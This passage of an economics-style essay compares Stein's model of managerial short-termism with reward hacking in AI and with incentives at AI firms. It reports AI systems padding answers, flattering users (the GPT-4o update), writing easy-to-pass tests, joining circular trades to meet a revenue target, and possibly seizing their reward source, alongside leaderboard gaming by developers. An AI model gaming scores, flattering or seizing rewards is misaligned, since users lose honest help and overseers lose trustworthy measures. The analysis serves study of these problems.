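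Stein's result carries over well when developers correct the scores themselves, as investors correct reported earnings. Suppose they discover that the system pads its answers, which adds ten points to each score. They can subtract ten points from every score to measure quality accurately. But training will still favour padding, because a padded answer still beats a plain one by ten points. Investors' correction fails to stop managers for the same reason. To stop the padding, developers have to reduce the points it adds, for example by deducting points for length.

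Developers can also retrain the reward model on the system's latest answers, which may remove the reward for padding. Wang and colleagues warn that this may not work, because systems and evaluators often end up with shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

### Losses now and losses later

The managers in Stein's model raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, but much reward hacking involves no such delay. A long, confident and wrong answer is bad as soon as the system writes it, and it scores well because the evaluator measures confidence better than accuracy.

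The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991 with a multitask model, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In their example, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell, a bonus for test scores would draw teachers away from creative problem-solving and towards test practice, so a fixed salary may serve pupils better. By the same reasoning, AI developers should sometimes weaken the reward for a quality they can measure in order to protect one they cannot.

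Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI directly. A system has a limited amount of effort to spread over several qualities of its work. Quality i matters to the designer with weight wᵢ, and the score rewards it with weight rᵢ if the evaluator measures it at all. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the score, as opposed to the designer's real aim, drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if the weights were

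λrᵢ + (1−λ)wᵢ for measured qualities, and (1−λ)wᵢ for unmeasured ones.

For example, suppose a system divides its effort within a single answer between friendliness and accuracy. The two matter equally, but the evaluator measures only friendliness, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is half and half. If w and r are all 1 and λ is 0.5, the system acts as if friendliness had a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5, so it spends 80% of its effort on friendliness. Compared with the even split, the score is 26% higher and the answer's total value is 5% lower. If λ is 0.9, friendliness gets 99% of the effort and the answer's total value is 23% lower than with the even split.

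Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, but their proof assumes that the evaluator ignores some qualities altogether. They argue that one overall score would not solve this, because a single number can control only one dimension of quality. This is mistaken, because their own measure of what the designer wants is a single number, and a score equal to it would cause no distortion. To avoid distortion, a score must respond to every quality in the right proportion, which is hard to achieve, but they don't show that it is impossible.

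Timing does matter in some cases. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In another, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

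A user can rate a reply within seconds, but the harm from constant validation may take weeks to appear. Training on those ratings therefore rewards the immediate gain without accounting for the later harm. This resembles the case in Stein's model where a manager sells every share today (π = 1) and the formula sets no limit on borrowing. Only the other reward signals could limit flattery, and OpenAI had weakened the most important one. The multitask model also explains part of the case, because a flattering reply is already less honest when the user reads it.

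Some AI safety researchers recommend "myopic" training as a safeguard, although training systems on longer-run results would seem the obvious remedy. They use the word in a different sense, to mean judging each action on its own and not by the rewards it leads to later, so that the system does not learn multi-step schemes. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a version in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In one of their experiments, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, an overseer judged the tests on their merits, and the model's reward for writing them did not depend on whether its program later passed, so it did not learn to make them easy.

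*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that over-optimization was less severe in simulated agents trained to be myopic. But a system trained this way will miss good long-term plans that its overseer fails to recognize.

A myopic manager neglects next year's losses, while a myopically trained system passes up chances to raise its later scores. The GPT-4o case is compatible with both senses of "myopic". A thumbs-up is immediate approval, as MONA requires, but MONA also depends on an overseer who thinks ahead, and the users who gave the thumbs-up mostly did not.

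### Whether the system wants its score

Managers inflate earnings because they want a high share price, but a trained system does not necessarily want a high score. Training makes behaviour that scored well more common, and the result may be a habit that persists even when it no longer earns the reward. Bengio and colleagues describe a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which normally lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway.

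Stein's logic can still apply despite this difference. Training strengthens a shortcut as long as using it slightly more raises the score, so it can produce the same behavior a calculating manager would choose, without any desire on the system's part. The remedy is less likely to work for AI systems. Rational managers stop inflating earnings if their company stops tying their wealth to the current share price, but a system that has learned to pad its answers may keep doing so when nobody is scoring them, until developers train it to stop.

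The gap could narrow as systems improve. Bengio and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system might pursue the reward itself and seize control of its source, as a grown bear might take the fish from its trainer's hand instead of performing tricks. The comparison with a manager already works better when an agent receives its target in words. When GPT-6 Astra proposed the $12,000 trade, for example, it stated what would count toward the score and when. But the managers in Stein's model all respond to the same incentives in the same way, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded differently from GPT-6 Astra.

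### How much optimization matters

Karwowski and colleagues summarize a 2022 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimized a language model against a reward model. The reward model had learned from a "gold standard" reward that represented what people wanted. As optimization continued, the language model's performance on the gold standard first rose and then fell, though the effect was weaker when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

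Stein's model has no counterpart to the rise, because it leaves out the ordinary effort that better incentives might encourage. As long as costs and required returns stay the same, π and α₀ also fix the borrowing at the same amount every year. By contrast, an AI system trained for longer on the same flawed score may move further from what its designers want.

AI developers can therefore stop optimizing while the proxy is still useful, an option Stein's investors lack. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, provided developers can put an upper bound on how far the proxy departs from the true goal. Developers also commonly penalize a system for moving away from its original behaviour. This penalty works rather like Stein's rising cost c(b), since it grows with each further step.

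Optimizing a proxy more heavily does not always reduce true performance. Karwowski and colleagues paired randomly generated goals with imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds, and true performance fell under heavier optimization in only 19.3% of their experiments. We can't infer from worlds this simple how often the problem arises in language models.

Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to worsen as models become more capable, because a stronger model can find more of an evaluator's blind spots. The coffee experiment gives this mixed support. GPT-6 Astra, which devised the circular trades, earned the second-highest profit of the eight models when there was no target. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, which earned the most, refused to take part in the trades. Kimi K3.1 Pro joined in every time under the revenue target, though without a target it had earned only about a quarter as much as GPT-6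 Astra.

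## Short-termism at AI firms

AI developers are companies that need investors, so Stein's model may apply to their managers directly as well as by analogy. Whether it does depends on who is harmed by a hasty decision.

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping security tests on a new model. If the firm can expect to lose more than that from theft of the model, skipping the tests is managerial myopia, and shareholders who planned to keep their shares would object if they knew. But most of the losses may fall on others, such as hospitals that criminals attack with the stolen model. In that case the firm may profit even in the long run by releasing its model before its rivals do. This is racing, and an owner who never sold a share would have the same reason to do it. If the firm also tells customers it ran the tests, it is misreporting.

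One decision can involve myopia, racing against competitors, and false statements, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Freeing managers from pressure over the share price would reduce myopia, but racing would be as profitable as before. Auditors can catch false statements, but this wouldn't stop a firm from racing, since it can do so without making any.

### Benchmark scores as an earnings figure

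Investors learn little from a young AI company's profits, so other figures matter more, such as its rank on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). On one benchmark, Chatbot Arena (also known as LM Arena), members of the public put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

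A high rating seems to be worth money. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the text passing through OpenRouter, which gives users access to many companies' models. Good models would attract users even if nobody ranked them, so this doesn't show how much the rating itself adds. Economists have begun to study the link between benchmarks and funding (e.g. Chan, 2026, *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*).

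*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using about two million votes. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that interpret images.

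Part of the gain from this practice is luck. The researchers, several of whom work for Meta's competitor Cohere, entered two identical copies of a model and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from it. The advantage shrinks as votes accumulate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that the expected gain from picking the luckiest of 27 versions is 45 points when models have a median of 163 votes. At 3,464 votes, the median when a model first appears on the public board, the projected gain is about 10 points.

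Some versions are also better at winning votes. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues then trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. When Arena data went from none of the training mix to 70% of it, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena ratings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models improved little on other tasks, so the proxy rose much more than the general quality it is meant to measure.

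A company can even raise its model's rank on a leaderboard without changing the model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that a model typically rose one to seven places, and in one case 15, when ten copies of another well-chosen model were added to the leaderboard.

Chatbot Arena's organizers wrote in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the version of Llama 4 it entered to appeal to voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This goes beyond picking a lucky score and is closer to misreporting than to Stein's model, because it could work only on readers who assumed that all the scores came from one model.

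Private testing could still turn into signal jamming. Once everyone expects companies to publish the best of many versions, a company that enters only one will look worse than it is and will have to pay for extra versions to keep its place.

### A contest for rank

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, built a formal model of developers who tune their models for a leaderboard. Each developer i has a model of underlying quality θᵢ, which the developers know but the leaderboard's designer does not. Developers choose how much effort eᵢ to spend on tuning, at a cost c(eᵢ), and each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. The score v(θᵢ, eᵢ) rises with quality and with effort, but effort has diminishing returns, and a weaker model needs at least as much extra effort to catch up at high scores as at low ones. The developer in place j receives a reward Rⱼ,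 such as customers or publicity. Each developer therefore maximizes

(reward for its rank) − c(eᵢ)

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer would gain by changing only its own effort. Chen and colleagues first prove that in any stable outcome the better models rank higher. The developer in last place then gets nothing for its effort, so it stops tuning. The developer above can now keep its place without tuning, so it stops as well, and the same reasoning continues up the board until nobody tunes. But this outcome lasts only if no developer would profit by overtaking the one directly above. If there is any place r for which

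cost of overtaking the developer in place r−1 < Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

then no stable outcome exists, at least if developers don't choose their effort at random.

Suppose first place is worth $6 million more than second, and the weaker of two developers must spend $2 million more than the stronger to match its score. If neither tunes, the weaker spends just over $2 million and takes the lead. The stronger spends a little to win it back, and they keep outbidding each other until the stronger spends more than $4 million. The weaker would need over $6 million to win, so it gives up. The stronger then has no reason to keep paying for tuning, and once it stops, the contest starts again.

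Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that the contest is unstable when the differences in reward between ranks are large compared with the cost of overtaking, although they twice attribute this instability to small differences.

In Stein's model, managers settle on a steady amount of borrowing, and investors correct for it. In the leaderboard model, nobody draws inferences from the scores, and the higher-ranked developer gets the reward even if everyone knows that tuning put it there. No developer is myopic, because whoever chooses to tune bears the downside immediately. In both models, nobody can safely stop alone. The leaderboard contest is a form of racing, because each developer's gain in rank is another's loss. It would be closer to Stein's model if tuning took staff away from work with later benefits and investors could not see the loss.

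Under the proposed remedy, the leaderboard would give every model the same training for the benchmark before testing it, leaving developers little to gain from further tuning. Chen and colleagues tried this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models, on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Without the common training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change a rank. After every model had received 3,000 steps of common training, changing a rank would take an estimated 384,668 extra steps. This estimate extends fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps that the researchers ran, so it is stronger evidence that overtaking gets much harder than it is for the exact number of steps. The remedy would also require companies that keep their models secret to let the leaderboard train them.

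Raman and colleagues assume that developers compete by making their models better. In their model, each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and creative writing, and weighs the cost against the share of comparisons it can expect to win. In their Arena data, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Companies improved most in the skills where they lagged, gaining about 4.8 points for each extra 10 points they trailed.

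If that assumption holds, the data show healthy competition. But a model can earn a higher rating because it is better or because its developer tuned it for Arena's voters, and the ratings don't show which. Chen and colleagues' reasoning also implies that tuning is more tempting when the top models have similar ratings, because overtaking a rival takes less effort.

### Start-ups, listings and data centres

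Stein expected start-ups to face less pressure because α₀, the earnings weight, is low for young companies. Lowering α₀ from 0.618 to 0.1 in the earlier worked example reduces the hurdle rate from 52% to about 22%.

That is reassuring only if investors judge the company by its earnings. If they judge it by revenue growth or a benchmark rank, the distortion depends on how much they revise their forecasts when that figure changes, which could be a lot. A stock market listing can also raise π, the price weight, because the company sells new shares, and founders and employees can usually sell some of theirs after several months. With π at 10% and α₀ still at 0.1, the hurdle rate is 34%. A listing also lets managers sell a large block of shares at once, the case in which Stein's distortion is greatest. Private companies face this pressure too, since they also sell shares to raise money.

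Stein also expected managers to spare long-term investments that investors can see, and spending on data centres fits this. *After the AI Crash* (2026) put the expected capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion for 2026. By October, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune) reported plans for as much as $740 billion without Oracle. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than their operations brought in.

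But heavy spending on data centres doesn't show that AI firms are patient about everything else. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years, so most of it doesn't reduce this year's earnings, whereas a safety researcher's salary usually does. Heavy spending can even result from concern for the share price. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, showed that managers who care about today's price invest too little when investors can't see how much they invest, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is. Data centres seem closer to the second situation, since investors can see the budgets but can only guess at the returns.

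### Safety work that investors cannot see

If Stein's reasoning applies to AI firms, they are likely to cut work such as safety testing and security, whose quality outsiders rarely learn about until something goes wrong. Companies seldom publish what they spend on this work, so most of the evidence comes from individual episodes.

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 may be an example of short-termism. OpenAI has said that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update because evaluations and trial users' reactions were positive. The company gave more weight to results that were easier to measure than to the testers' impressions. It then had to withdraw the update, so it bore part of the harm itself, as a firm does when its managers are myopic. However, an honest misjudgement would look the same.

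In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers accused it of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The dispute matters here because outside evaluators are among the few people who can show investors and customers a company's safety work, and they will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them. It is not evidence that OpenAI cut its safety work.

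The clearest evidence against short-termism comes from Anthropic, which has delayed its own models even though delays are expensive when rivals are close behind. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial, large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

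*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is still evidence against myopia because Anthropic gave up six weeks, and a small benefit to everyone else is to be expected if rivals carry on and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. But investors knew about the delay because Amodei announced it, so it reveals little about how the company treats safety work that they cannot see.

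### Control of the company

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 with a structure that gives ordinary shareholders very little power. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote.

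This removes one of Stein's reasons for managers to care about the current share price, because a hostile bidder cannot buy control. The trustees also have no shares of their own to sell. Anthropic delayed its training within five weeks of the filing, when a company would normally want to look its best, which suggests that the insulation from market pressure may be working.

Other reasons to care about the share price remain. Anthropic needs money for computing power, and a higher price lets it raise that money by selling fewer shares. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their controlling vote. Founders who want their gifts to be large will care about the price at the time they give. Giving everything in one year would act like a high π, while spreading the gifts over many years would distort their decisions much less. Insulation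 also raises Jensen's old worry that managers will waste money when shareholders cannot remove them.

It also does nothing about racing, the main objection of Anthropic's critics. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite its decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

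Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This is a defence of racing, and whether it is right does not depend on whether the company's managers are myopic. The delay that Amodei announced twelve days after the statement was a voluntary, unilateral pause that other companies have no obligation to match.

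OpenAI's structure also limits shareholders' power. Under the arrangement it announced in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company. Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to directly hold shares in Anthropic, but the foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, so its grant money depends on the price at which it sells them. If it sells them gradually, it has little reason to want an inflated price in any particular year, but it would have a reason if it sold a large number at once.
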